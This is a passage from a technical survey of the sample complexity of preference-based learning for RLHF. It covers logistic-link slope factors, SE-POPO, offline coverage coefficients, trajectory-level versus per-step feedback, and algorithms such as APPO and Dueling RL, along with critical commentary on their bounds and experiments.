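$$\sigma'(z_1)\,\ge\,\sigma'(z_2)\,e^{-|z_1-z_2|},\qquad \int_0^1\sigma'\big(z_1+v(z_2-z_1)\big)\,dv\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma'(z_1)}{1+|z_1-z_2|}.$$

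A proof can then use the slope at each observation instead of the smallest slope anywhere. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) requires only that $|\sigma''|$ be at most a constant times $\sigma'$, so the technique also works for other link functions.

The effect on regret bounds is large. The last column sets $d=1$, $\kappa=1{,}000$ and $T=1{,}000{,}000$ rounds, and ignores constants and logarithms.

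| Algorithm | Order of the regret bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-UCB (Filippi and colleagues, 2010) | $\kappa d\sqrt T$ | 1,000,000 |
| Logistic-UCB-1 (Faury and colleagues) | $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$ | 32,000 |
| Logistic-UCB-2 (Faury and colleagues) | $d\sqrt T+\kappa d^2$ | 2,000 |
| OFULog (Abeille and colleagues) | $d\sqrt{T/\kappa_*}$, plus at most $\kappa d^2$ | 32, plus at most 1,000 |

Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020) introduced OFULog in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*. Here $\kappa_*$ is one divided by the slope at the best action, and the example takes it to equal $\kappa$. The leading term of OFULog's bound gets smaller as the curve gets flatter, and they proved a matching lower bound. The $\kappa d^2$ term covers early rounds in which the learner tries actions that nearly always fail, and it can be much smaller when there are few such actions.

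A flat curve helps here because regret is measured in lost successes, and near the best action a misjudgement hardly changes the chance of success. In RLHF, regret is measured in reward. Two responses that beat the same weak response 99.3% and 99.995% of the time differ by less than one percentage point in success, but by 5 in reward. So the favourable $\sqrt{T/\kappa_*}$ rate doesn't transfer to preference learning.

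The technique does transfer when the learner chooses both responses. As the learner improves, both responses become good, so the gap between their rewards shrinks and the slope approaches 1/4. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) uses this for linear rewards. According to *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026), its algorithm weights comparisons by an estimate of the local slope. The proof bounds the reward gaps between compared responses by the regret, so the worst slope appears only in lower-order terms. Ben Yahmed and colleagues' bound for general classes has the same form.

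Calling a term "lower-order" can be misleading, though, because $\kappa d^2$ exceeds $d\sqrt T$ until $T$ reaches $(\kappa d)^2$. With 10 features and a largest gap of 5, this threshold is about 2 million comparisons. With 4,096 features and a largest gap of 10, it is about $8\times10^{15}$.

For offline learning with linear rewards, self-concordance removes most of the second factor. Let $g_i$ be the true gap in comparison $i$, let $G$ be the largest possible gap, and weight the data covariance by the local slopes:

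$$H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma'(g_i)\,z_iz_i^\top.$$

Suppose $H$ is invertible. The optimality condition for the MLE and the second inequality above give $\|\Delta\|_H\le(1+2G)\,\|\nabla f(\theta^*)\|_{H^{-1}}$. The noise in comparison $i$ has variance exactly $\sigma'(g_i)$, so the squared gradient norm has expectation $d/n$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta\|_H^2\;\le\;(1+2G)^2\,\frac dn.$$

This bound has no exponential factor. Converting it to the unweighted norm brings back one factor of $\kappa$, giving $\kappa(1+2G)^2d/n$ instead of $\kappa^2d/n$. That is 50 times smaller at $G=10$, but only about 20% smaller at $G=5$. The $2G$ in $1+2G$ stands for the largest error in a compared gap, so the factor shrinks towards 1 as more data reduces that error. The error in a given direction of feature space has no large factor if annotators made many close comparisons that varied in that direction.

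### Comparing with a weak opponent

Suppose A has a reward of 10, C has 9 and B has 0. If annotators compare A with C directly, it takes about 20 comparisons for the difference between their rewards to equal two standard errors. If annotators compare A and C only with B, splitting the comparisons evenly, it takes about 240,000. An online algorithm has the same problem if it always compares the current policy's responses with the reference policy's, because the current policy improves until it nearly always wins.

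Xie and colleagues, who developed the online method XPO, asked whether any algorithm could avoid the factor exponential in $R$, the largest possible reward gap. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) answered in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* with SE-POPO, which replaces the opponent as the policy improves.

1. Start with the reference policy as the opponent.
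2. For $T$ rounds, let the current policy write one response and the opponent the other, and ask an annotator to choose. After each round, refit the reward and the policy that goes with it.
3. Mix the policies from these rounds equally and make the mixture the new opponent. Run $\lceil R\rceil$ such intervals and return the last mixture.

The refitting step maximizes the likelihood plus a bonus that encourages exploration. Earlier methods add a bonus for high predicted reward, which favours very large reward estimates that the comparisons can't check. SE-POPO's bonus is the predicted probability of beating the opponent,

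$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_r,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_r$ is the policy that $r$ would produce and $\pi_{\text{sam}}$ is the opponent. Raising a predicted gap from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01 to this probability. Theorem 4.4 shows that, over one interval, the total shortfall in win rate against the opponent is of order $\sqrt{dT\log|\mathcal R|}$, up to logarithms and a term for the KL penalty. Here $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards. No power of $\kappa$ appears, because the theorem measures the shortfall in probability.

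Lemma 4.1 converts win rates back to rewards. Let $y^*$ be the best response, $y'$ the opponent's response and $y$ any response at most 1 better than $y'$. Then

$$r^*(x,y^*)-r^*(x,y)\;\le\;20R\,\big[P(y^*\succ y')-P(y\succ y')\big].$$

The proof has three cases. By assumption, $y$ beats $y'$ at most 73.1% of the time.

- If $y^*$ beats $y'$ more than 80% of the time, the win rates differ by more than 1/20. The reward gap is at most $R$, so the inequality holds.
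- If $y$ beats $y'$ less than 45% of the time, the same argument applies, because $y^*$ wins at least half the time.
- Otherwise both reward gaps to $y'$ lie between −0.5 and 1.5, where the slope is at least 0.149, more than the 1/20 that the inequality needs.

The lemma doesn't apply to a response whose reward exceeds the opponent's by more than 1, but writing such a response is already progress. Suppose the opponent's reward is 10 below the best on some prompt. A response that improves on the opponent's by at most 1 has a win rate at least 27 percentage points below that of the best response, so a policy with a nearly optimal win rate rarely improves by so little. Each interval therefore reduces the largest remaining shortfall by 1 on nearly all prompts until it is at most 1, so the last interval compares good responses with good opponents.

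Up to logarithms, the chance that this fails somewhere is of order $R^2\sqrt{d\log|\mathcal R|/T}$, and a failure can cost $R$ in reward. An average loss below $\varepsilon$ thus takes $T$ of order $dR^6\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon^2$. With $\lceil R\rceil$ intervals, Theorem 4.5 gives a sample complexity of order

$$\frac{d\,R^7\log|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Ignoring constants, $R^7$ is about 78,000 at $R=5$, while $\kappa^2$ is about 23,000. At $R=10$, $R^7$ is 10 million and $\kappa^2$ is about 490 million. The polynomial bound is smaller than one with $\kappa^2$ only when $R$ is above about 7, and smaller than one with a single factor of $\kappa$ only when $R$ is above about 22. It shows that exponential growth in $R$ is avoidable in principle, but it isn't an improvement for moderate rewards.

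The theorem also doesn't cover linear rewards under Bradley–Terry, because it assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, and those rewards make them logistic. Chen and colleagues extend the result by replacing $d$ with a more general complexity coefficient. For logistic models, the standard bounds on this coefficient grow with the ratio of the largest slope to the smallest, so the exponential factor could return through the coefficient unless a finer analysis excludes it.

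### The experiments

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model in place of human annotators. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and with iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh responses without a bonus.

| After three rounds | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Average reward on held-out prompts | −2.33 | −2.09 | −2.03 |
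| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO leads in every row, but its margin over XPO on held-out prompts is tiny, and the table has no error bars. The AlpacaEval margin is larger, but the researchers also used AlpacaEval to choose the strength of the bonus. Of nine academic benchmarks, SE-POPO was best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

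The code also differs from the algorithm in the theorem. In the code, both responses come from the current policy, so the opponent changes every round. The bonus omits the newly sampled response, because generating it was too slow, and only lowers the probability of the opponent's response. In the third round, the bonus has zero strength. The table therefore provides little evidence about replacing the opponent at intervals.

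An ablation with iterative DPO tests the argument about weak opponents more directly. When both responses came from the current policy, the win rate against the initial model rose from 87.0% after two rounds to 91.2% after three, and the average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02. When the initial model wrote the second response, the win rate rose from 86.8% to 89.4% and the average reward from −4.09 to −2.63. (The printed table swaps the two final rewards, which contradicts both the text and the main results.) The final win rates differ by less than 2 points while the rewards differ by 2.6, roughly as expected where the curve is flat.

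### Close calls are noisy but cheap

Large reward gaps are a problem because everyone agrees, and small gaps might seem as bad because the choices are nearly random. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that near-zero gaps give almost indistinguishable preference signals. When the true gap $\Delta$ between two responses is small, telling which is better at two standard errors takes about $16/\Delta^2$ comparisons.

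But picking the wrong response then loses only the gap $\Delta$. Suppose a developer compares two responses 100 times and keeps the one that wins more often. The expected loss peaks at about 0.034, when the gap is about 0.15, because mistakes lose little at smaller gaps and are rare at larger ones. This trade-off produces the ordinary $1/\sqrt n$ rate, with no exponential factor. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* also proves that total regret in online RLHF stays bounded forever under conditions that rule out arbitrarily small positive regret.

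So a large reward gap does little harm when a developer is choosing between the two responses that annotators compared. The exponential factor arises when the developer has to choose between two good responses and annotators compared each of them only with a bad one.

### Is the factor necessary offline?

In offline learning, the learner can't change which responses were compared, and for some datasets the exponential factor is unavoidable. In the setting of Zhan and colleagues, two separate distributions generate the responses in each pair. Suppose one produces A or C with equal probability and the other always produces B. The rewards are 0 for B, 9.5 for C, and either 10 or 9 for A. A has a 96% chance of winning all of 1,000 comparisons with B if its reward is 10, and an 88% chance if its reward is 9. The two cases nearly always produce the same data, so any method will often choose wrongly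 between A and C in one of them.

Applied to a general loss $\varepsilon$, the same argument shows that every method needs on the order of $\kappa/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons here, even though both good responses are common in the data and the coverage coefficient is at most $\sqrt2$. FREEHAND's bound has $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$, so one of its two factors of $\kappa$ is necessary under this measure of coverage, but the need for the second is unproven. For linear rewards, the calculation with local slopes replaces the second factor in the estimation error with a polynomial in the largest gap.

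The published lower bounds don't show that the bounds have to grow this fast. The one by Zhu and colleagues holds the size of the rewards fixed, and the one by Shah and colleagues falls as the largest reward gap grows. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) study the case where the learner picks the pairs to compare. They also leave the question open, because they prove their leading term optimal only up to a constant that depends on the largest gap.

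The data are less bad if both responses come from the same model, as is common for language models. Suppose the model writes A and C 1% of the time each and B otherwise, with rewards of 10, 9 and 0 as before. One comparison in 5,000 is then between A and C, and about 100,000 comparisons are enough to tell them apart. Using only the comparisons with B would take about 6 million. Raising the rewards of A and C by the same amount would increase the 6 million but not the 100,000, so the exponential growth stops at a level that depends on how often the model writes good responses.

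Recent offline work still relies on the worst-case constant. The guarantees in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) build on Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues, so they also depend on the smallest slope. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has annotators compare single actions instead of whole trajectories to keep $\kappa$ from growing with trajectory length.

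The factor $e^{2/\beta}$ in the bounds of Wu and colleagues for objectives with a KL penalty can't come from the logistic function, because *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) obtains the same dependence on $\beta$ when the learner observes numeric rewards. That paper also removes the eluder dimension from their online regret bound, but the factor remains. For rewards with a range of $R$ instead of 1, the factor becomes $e^{2R/\beta}$, so these bounds grow exponentially with $R$ even where the slope of the logistic function doesn't affect them.

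## Is learning from comparisons of whole trajectories harder than learning from numeric rewards?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner receives a number after every step. An annotator who compares two whole trajectories gives less information, because the feedback is a choice instead of a number and comes once instead of after each of the $H$ steps. Replacing numbers with choices adds little difficulty when reward gaps are moderate. Judging only whole trajectories can add much more. For some fixed datasets, no amount of whole-trajectory feedback reveals the better policy, even when the feedback is numeric.

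### Turning choices into rewards

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) study the online setting. They place a preference-to-reward interface between the annotators and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

1. Run a random policy once and keep the resulting trajectory $\tau_0$ as a fixed opponent. Treat every reward in the class as a candidate.
2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, check how far the candidates disagree about the gap $r(\tau)-r(\tau_0)$. If they agree to within $2\varepsilon_0$, return the gap that any one of them gives, without asking a human.
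3. Otherwise, ask annotators to compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ $m$ times. Return the gap at which the link function matches the share of wins.
4. Drop every candidate whose squared errors, summed over all the trajectories that annotators have judged, exceed $\varepsilon_0^2/4$.

The algorithm has to tolerate small errors in its rewards. Let $g$ be the largest error at which it still finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and set $\varepsilon_0=g/2$. Theorem 4 of Wang and colleagues then states that the algorithm needs no more interactions with the environment than it would with numeric rewards. Up to logarithms, the number of human comparisons is of order

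$$\frac{d^2\kappa^2}{g^2},$$

where $d$ is the eluder dimension of the reward class after adding an arbitrary constant to each reward.

When the interface sends a trajectory to annotators, two remaining candidates differ on it by at least $2\varepsilon_0$, yet their squared differences on all earlier judged trajectories sum to at most $\varepsilon_0^2$. By the definition of the eluder dimension, this can happen at most $d$ times. Step 4 keeps the true reward if each label is accurate to within $\varepsilon_0/(2\sqrt d)$, which takes about $\kappa^2 d/\varepsilon_0^2$ comparisons per trajectory. Multiplying by $d$ gives the bound. A robot simulator could therefore run ten million trajectories instead of one million without needing more human judgements.

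The bound can still be enormous. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with $d=10$ and $g=0.1$ it is about 260,000 if annotators compare single steps with rewards between 0 and 1. If they compare trajectories with total rewards between 0 and 10, it is about 5 trillion, because $\kappa$ rises from 5 to 22,000. Large reward gaps are also likely, because a random trajectory tends to earn a low reward. The interface also requires $m$ independent judgements of the same pair, so asking one person repeatedly would not work.

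The number of comparisons also depends on how much error the algorithm tolerates. For small finite problems, this tolerance, $g$, is about $\varepsilon/H$. Wang and colleagues show how to make any algorithm tolerant, but only to errors of order $1/\mathcal{C}$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the number of interactions it needs. The number of comparisons then grows as $\mathcal{C}^2$, which removes the advantage of asking humans rarely.

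If annotators judge whole trajectories, the interface returns one number per trajectory, and the algorithm must be able to learn from that. The theorem therefore shows that comparisons can replace numeric rewards for whole trajectories, but not that they can replace a reward at every step.

### When choices cannot replace numbers

Theorem 4 assumes that the learner knows the link function and that its slope is positive everywhere. Wang and colleagues prove in two lemmas that without these assumptions the best policy can be impossible to identify.

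For an unknown link (Lemma 2), suppose a safe action always leads to outcome B. A risky action leads to A a third of the time and to C otherwise. Even with unlimited comparisons of the three outcomes, two links can explain the same win rates:

| | A against B | B against C | A against C | Value of risky minus safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed win rate | 95% | 73% | 98% | |
| Gap under the logistic link | 3 | 1 | 4 | +0.33 |
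| Gap under another increasing link | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.17 |

The risky action is better under the logistic link and worse under the other.

Lemma 3 covers a link without a slope, such as one where the better outcome always wins. Annotators then always choose A over B and B over C, whether B is nearly as good as A or barely better than C. The safe action is right in the first case and the risky one is right in the second. The comparisons can't distinguish the two cases, because only annotators' disagreements provide evidence of how large a gap is, and here annotators never disagree.

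Accurate numeric ratings of A, B and C would settle both cases. The lemmas matter less when a policy fully controls its outcome and only has to find the best one, because knowing the order of the outcomes is enough to find it.

### Two steps and only their sum

For offline learning, Zhan and colleagues distinguish two coverage coefficients. The per-step coefficient is the largest ratio of how often the target policy takes an action in a state at a given step to how often the data contain that action in that state at that step. The per-trajectory coefficient is the largest such ratio for complete trajectories.

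Their Proposition 2 states that the per-trajectory coefficient can be $C^H$ when the per-step coefficient is only $C$. The printed proof instead builds a case where the per-trajectory coefficient is infinite, but a simpler case gives exactly $C^H$. Suppose there is one state, the target policy always chooses A, and each action in the data is independently A with probability $1/C$. With $C=2$ and $H=30$ steps, the per-trajectory coefficient is about a billion.

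A guarantee that needed only per-step coverage would therefore be far better. Theorem 2 of Zhan and colleagues rules this out in their setting, even when the total reward is a sum of rewards for each step. The idea needs only two steps and two actions:

| Trajectory | Share of the data | Total if A earns 1 and B earns 0 | Total if A earns 0 and B earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 50% | 1 | 1 |
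| B, then A | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| A, then A | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| B, then B | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Each action makes up half the data at each step, so the per-step coefficient of every policy is at most 2. But every observed trajectory has a total of 1, so under both rewards, either trajectory in a comparison is equally likely to be preferred. The learner can't tell whether to repeat A or B, and whatever it does, it loses at least 1 under one of the two rewards. Numeric ratings of the totals wouldn't help, because every rating would be 1. A single trajectory with a reward at each step would be enough to show which action to repeat.

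Zhan and colleagues describe this as the first theoretical separation between offline learning from preferences and standard offline learning. In the example, the difficulty comes from the missing per-step rewards, not from the use of comparisons.

Their Theorem 3 shows that, for large $N$, every method loses at least order $\sqrt{(C-1)/N}$ on some problem whose per-trajectory coefficient is at most $C$. This nearly matches how FREEHAND's upper bound depends on $C$ and $N$. However, when $C$ is at least 2, the data in the hard case contain only two trajectories, one that always uses the first action and one that always uses the second. The per-step coefficient there is also $C$, so Theorem 3 can't show that per-trajectory coverage is the right measure, a conclusion that rests on Theorem 2 instead.

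### The assumption that changes the answer

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that per-step coverage is enough after all. In their Theorem 4, annotators compare whole trajectories under the Bradley–Terry model and the learner fits a per-step reward by maximum likelihood. The error in the reward gap between any two policies is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\,V e^{2V}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}\,L}{n}},$$

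where $V$ is the largest total reward, $C_{\text{step}}$ is the larger of the two policies' per-step coefficients, and $L$ is a logarithmic term for the size of the class and the failure probability.

The two-step example satisfies every condition of this theorem except the one on how the data are generated. The rewards add up over steps, the true reward is one of two candidates, and every policy has good per-step coverage. But Jia and colleagues assume that the trajectories come from a single Markov policy, which chooses each action based only on the current state. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution over trajectories, and their example relies on this because B always follows A and A always follows B. A Markov policy with the same per-step frequencies would choose A or B with equal probability at each step, regardless of its earlier choice. Half of its trajectories would then be A,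 A or B, B, and comparisons involving them would quickly reveal which action earns the reward.

The proof depends on the same assumption. Let $f$ be the error in the fitted reward at each step and $f(\tau)$ its sum along a trajectory. The main lemma states that, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]\;\le\;H^3\,C_{\text{step}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

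Errors at different steps could cancel in the data but not under $\pi$. The argument against this has three parts.

- Fix a state that the data visit often. Under a Markov policy, what happened before that state is independent of what happens after it. If the total error is nearly always small, the error accumulated before the state must therefore be nearly constant, and so must the error after it.
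- States where this fails are rare in the data. By per-step coverage, they are at most $C_{\text{step}}$ times as common under $\pi$.
- On all other trajectories, the error accumulated so far depends almost entirely on the current state. The error at each step is then close to the difference between two numbers attached to neighbouring states, and these differences cancel along any path.

The learner may still assign reward to the wrong steps, but the totals come out right.

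In the two-step example, $f(\tau)$ is 0 throughout the data and 2 or −2 for a policy that repeats an action, so the inequality fails. The inequality weakens gradually if the policy that generated the data repeats its first action with a small probability $\rho$. As $\rho$ falls from 50% to 1%, the per-step coefficient stays at 2 while the amount of data needed rises about 50-fold. Adding the previous action to the state would make this policy Markov, but then "A after A" would be a rare state–action pair, and the per-step coefficient would rise accordingly.

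This matters for datasets that pool trajectories from several policies, because the steps in each trajectory are correlated when they all come from the same policy. Pooling is harmless if one policy covers the target well on its own. If a Markov policy supplied a share $w$ of the data, the lemma holds with that policy's coefficient divided by $w$.

The theorem helps little with language models, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. If each token is an action, the state is all the text so far, and the last state contains nearly the whole response. Suppose each of 100 tokens in a target response has probability 1/2 under the reference policy. Then the per-trajectory coefficient and the per-step coefficient at the last token are both about $10^{30}$. The theorem is more useful for robots, whose current position and speed can summarize the past.

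The factor $e^{2V}$ is also worse than in FREEHAND's bound. At $V=5$ it is about 22,000, while $\kappa$ is 150.

### What one label per trajectory costs

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out the price more exactly. They also assume a Markov policy behind the data. In their basic setting, each step has a reward between 0 and 1, and the learner sees one number per trajectory, between 0 and $H$, whose average is the total reward. Their algorithm, OPAC, fits per-step rewards to these numbers and judges each policy pessimistically. It needs on the order of

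$$\frac{H^4\,C_{\text{step}}(\pi^*)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories, where the coefficient concerns only the best policy $\pi^*$. The guarantee requires a rich class of value functions, which must contain, for every candidate reward, the result of a one-step update of any function in the class.

A matching lower bound shows that the factor $H^4$ is unavoidable. The hard case is a chain with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions. Ren and Xie compare this bound with a known lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for learning with rewards at each step, and conclude that losing per-step rewards adds one factor of $H$.

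On a chain like this, the price depends heavily on how noisy the single label is. Suppose coin tosses chose the actions in the data:

| Feedback | Standard error of one step's reward gap | Trajectories needed, in order of size |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy reward at every step | $1/\sqrt n$ | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The sum of those noisy rewards | $\sqrt{H/n}$ | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| A label of 0 or $H$ whose average is the total | $H/\sqrt n$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |

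Seeing only the sum of a trajectory's rewards weakens the guarantee by a factor of $H$, and seeing only an all-or-nothing label weakens it by another factor of $H$. A careful score for a whole trajectory is therefore much more useful than a label of success or failure.

Ren and Xie extend OPAC to comparisons and keep the same leading dependence on $H$ and coverage. Their bound also includes constants for the preference model over total rewards from 0 to $H$, which Ren and Xie treat as fixed. But under Bradley–Terry, the model's smallest slope over that range falls exponentially with $H$ unless the reward per step shrinks as trajectories get longer. Markov data therefore remove the exponential factor that comes from coverage, but existing bounds still have the one that comes from large reward gaps.

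All the results so far also assume that a trajectory's reward is the sum of its step rewards. Some tasks instead succeed only if all $H$ steps succeed, such as a proof, where one invalid step is enough to fail. Ren and Xie show that for such tasks, any offline learner may need about $2^{H-2}$ trajectories to bring its expected shortfall in success probability below 1/8, even with Markov data and a per-step coefficient of at most 2. For 30 steps, that is about 270 million trajectories. This is like opening a combination lock with two settings per dial, where random attempts almost never work and a failed attempt doesn't show which dial was wrong. With feedback on each dial, a handful of attempts would be enough. Ren and Xie also identify other ways of combining step rewards that remain learnable, provided that the combined outcome preserves enough of the differences between step rewards.

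### Getting the steps back

Annotators could compare two actions in the same state instead of two whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues analyse this for annotators who judge each action by the total reward it would lead to under optimal play afterwards. The reward gap is then only the difference one action makes, which can keep $\kappa$ small. In the two-step example, annotators would say whether A or B is better at each step. But they would have to know how the best policy continues, which is hard in a long task.

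A developer who can restart the system from intermediate states can also run a fixed policy from each state and action and use the outcomes to estimate the action's value. Jia and colleagues prove that the action's advantage works as a per-step reward. The advantage is the expected total reward after the action minus the expected total from that state under the fixed policy. For any policy, the expected sum of these advantages along a trajectory equals that policy's expected total reward minus a constant, so the best policy stays the same.

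Summing the expected total after each action, without the subtraction, can rank a worse path above a better one. Suppose one path earns 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, while another earns 0 and then 0.9. The sum is 1 for the better path and 1.8 for the worse one, because the delayed 0.9 is included in the expected total at both steps.

### An algorithm that can run

FREEHAND requires searching over a confidence set, which nobody knows how to do for neural networks. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose an algorithm called APPO that replaces the set with a game between a policy and a reward.

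1. Fit a reward $\hat r$ to the comparisons and a model of the environment's transitions to a larger set of unlabelled trajectories.
2. Find the value function that makes the current policy look worst relative to the policy behind the data. Add a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, if the reward implied by this value function disagrees with $\hat r$ about the gaps between stored trajectories.
3. Raise the probability of actions to which the value function gives a high value.
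4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds and return the average policy.

Searching over value functions avoids running each new policy. A value function and a policy together determine the step rewards, and Kang and Oh can compute the policy's advantage over the data from stored states alone. Neural networks can approximate steps 2 and 3 by ordinary gradient training, although the theorem assumes the optimization in step 2 succeeds.

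Theorem 4.1 guarantees a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ with a number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{C_{\text{traj}}^2\,\kappa^2\,H\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C_{\text{traj}}$ is the per-trajectory coefficient of the best policy and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards for one step. The number of unlabelled trajectories grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. That may be acceptable, since no human has to judge them.

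Kang and Oh say that APPO needs a number of comparisons that matches FREEHAND's. This holds if one measures coverage by ratios of reward errors, as a footnote permits. With the density ratio used in the theorem itself, FREEHAND needs a number of comparisons proportional to $C_{\text{traj}}$, while APPO needs a number proportional to $C_{\text{traj}}^2$. The theorem also sets $\lambda$ above $C_{\text{traj}}$, and a developer would rarely know the value of $C_{\text{traj}}$.

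The APPO paper cites the lower bound of Zhan and colleagues to justify relying on per-trajectory coverage. But it defines policies as Markov and assumes that one such policy generated the data, which excludes the example behind Theorem 2. Per-trajectory coverage is sufficient for APPO's guarantee, but the cited result doesn't show that it is necessary in this setting.

Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. A program labelled pairs of 25-step segments using the true reward, and recorded a tie when the totals differed by 12.5 or less. Averaging the reported success rates over the tasks gives:

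| Training method | 500 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, a standard offline algorithm, with a reward fitted to comparisons | 49% | 51% |
| APPO | 54% | 56% |
| IQL with the true reward at every step | 86% | 86% |

The last row, which doesn't use comparisons, beats the first by 35 points or more with the same basic algorithm, and doubling the number of comparisons barely narrows the gap. However, the two rows don't use the same amount of feedback, since the last has the true reward for every stored step. APPO's lead over IQL with a fitted reward also varies by task. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, compared with 0.3% for IQL, but only 27% of the time at sweeping, compared with 87% for IQL. The labels contain no random errors, so the test provides little evidence about how well APPO works with noisy annotators.

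### What ratings add to comparisons

One can derive the Bradley–Terry model by supposing that an annotator forms an impression of each response, equal to its reward plus a random error from a Gumbel distribution, and picks the response with the higher impression. A comparison then records only which impression was higher. If annotators reported both impressions as numbers, the difference would estimate the reward gap with a variance of about 3.3 per pair, whatever the gap. With comparisons, the variance is one divided by the slope, so the loss of information depends on the gap:

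| True reward gap | Comparisons worth one pair of ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 46 |
| 10 | 6,700 |

When two trajectories have similar rewards, comparisons are almost as informative as ratings. The Mechanical Turk experiments by Shah and colleagues suggest that real ratings are often noisier than assumed here. If the errors in ratings were twice as large, comparisons would be more informative for all reward gaps below about 2.4.

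A developer who has both can fit them together. Let $g_i$ be the model's reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses in pair $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the rated gap, and let $v$ be the variance of its error. If the errors in ratings are roughly normal and independent of the choices, the developer minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\left[-\log\sigma(g_i)+\frac{(g_i-\Delta_i)^2}{2v}\right].$$

The information in each pair becomes $p(1-p)+1/v$, which can no longer fall to almost zero at large gaps, so $v$ limits the harm from $\kappa$. With $v=13$ and a gap of 10, a rated pair carries about 1,700 times as much information as a comparison alone. The same loss works for DPO if $g_i$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-probability ratios. Where everyone prefers the same response, the choice term alone would keep increasing the gap, but the rating term pulls it back towards $\Delta_i$.

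The independence assumption is doubtful when one person gives both the rating and the choice. Raters may also use their own scales, which brings back the problem of an unknown link. Ratings of whole trajectories also can't separate the two rewards in the two-step example.

| Setting | Compared with numeric rewards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Online, known link, numbers and choices for the same trajectories | Equally hard in environment samples | Wang and colleagues' interface, at the price of human comparisons that grow with $\kappa^2$ |
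| Unknown or flat link, outcomes partly random | Harder, sometimes impossible | Choices may not determine the size of the gaps |
| Offline, rewards add up, one Markov policy behind the data, small total rewards | Equally hard, up to a power of $H$ | Jia and colleagues; Ren and Xie |
| The same, but comparisons only and total rewards that grow with $H$ | Unknown | Existing bounds grow exponentially with the total reward |
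| Offline, arbitrary correlations between steps | Harder, sometimes impossible | Theorem 2 of Zhan and colleagues, which also applies to numeric totals |
| Offline, success only if every step succeeds | Harder, exponentially in $H$ | Ren and Xie |
| Language model with all previous text as the state | Equally hard in terms of coverage | Per-step and per-trajectory coverage coincide |

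## How much does it help to choose which responses are compared?

Choosing the comparisons helps most when the reference policy rarely produces the best responses. A fixed dataset may miss them, and a learner that samples only from its current policy may take exponentially long to find them. The advantage largely disappears with a strong KL penalty, which keeps every candidate policy close to the reference policy.

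Learners differ in what they can choose. With a fixed pool of response pairs, a learner chooses only which pairs annotators judge. An online learner chooses the policies that generate the responses. Some methods do both, first choosing two policies and then deciding whether their responses are worth having an annotator compare.

### Optimism

Optimism means judging a policy by the most favourable reward consistent with the data. If that reward is right, the policy does well, and if it is wrong, the next comparisons reveal the error and the policy's estimated value falls. Optimism therefore works online but is dangerous with a fixed dataset, where no new comparisons arrive to correct the error.

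*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) applies a related idea to linear rewards for whole trajectories. When the learner knows how the environment behaves, each of the $T$ rounds has four steps.

1. Fit the reward parameter by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every policy that could still be the best, given the uncertainty in the fit.
3. Among these, choose the two policies whose reward gap is most uncertain.
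4. Run both policies and ask an annotator to compare the trajectories.

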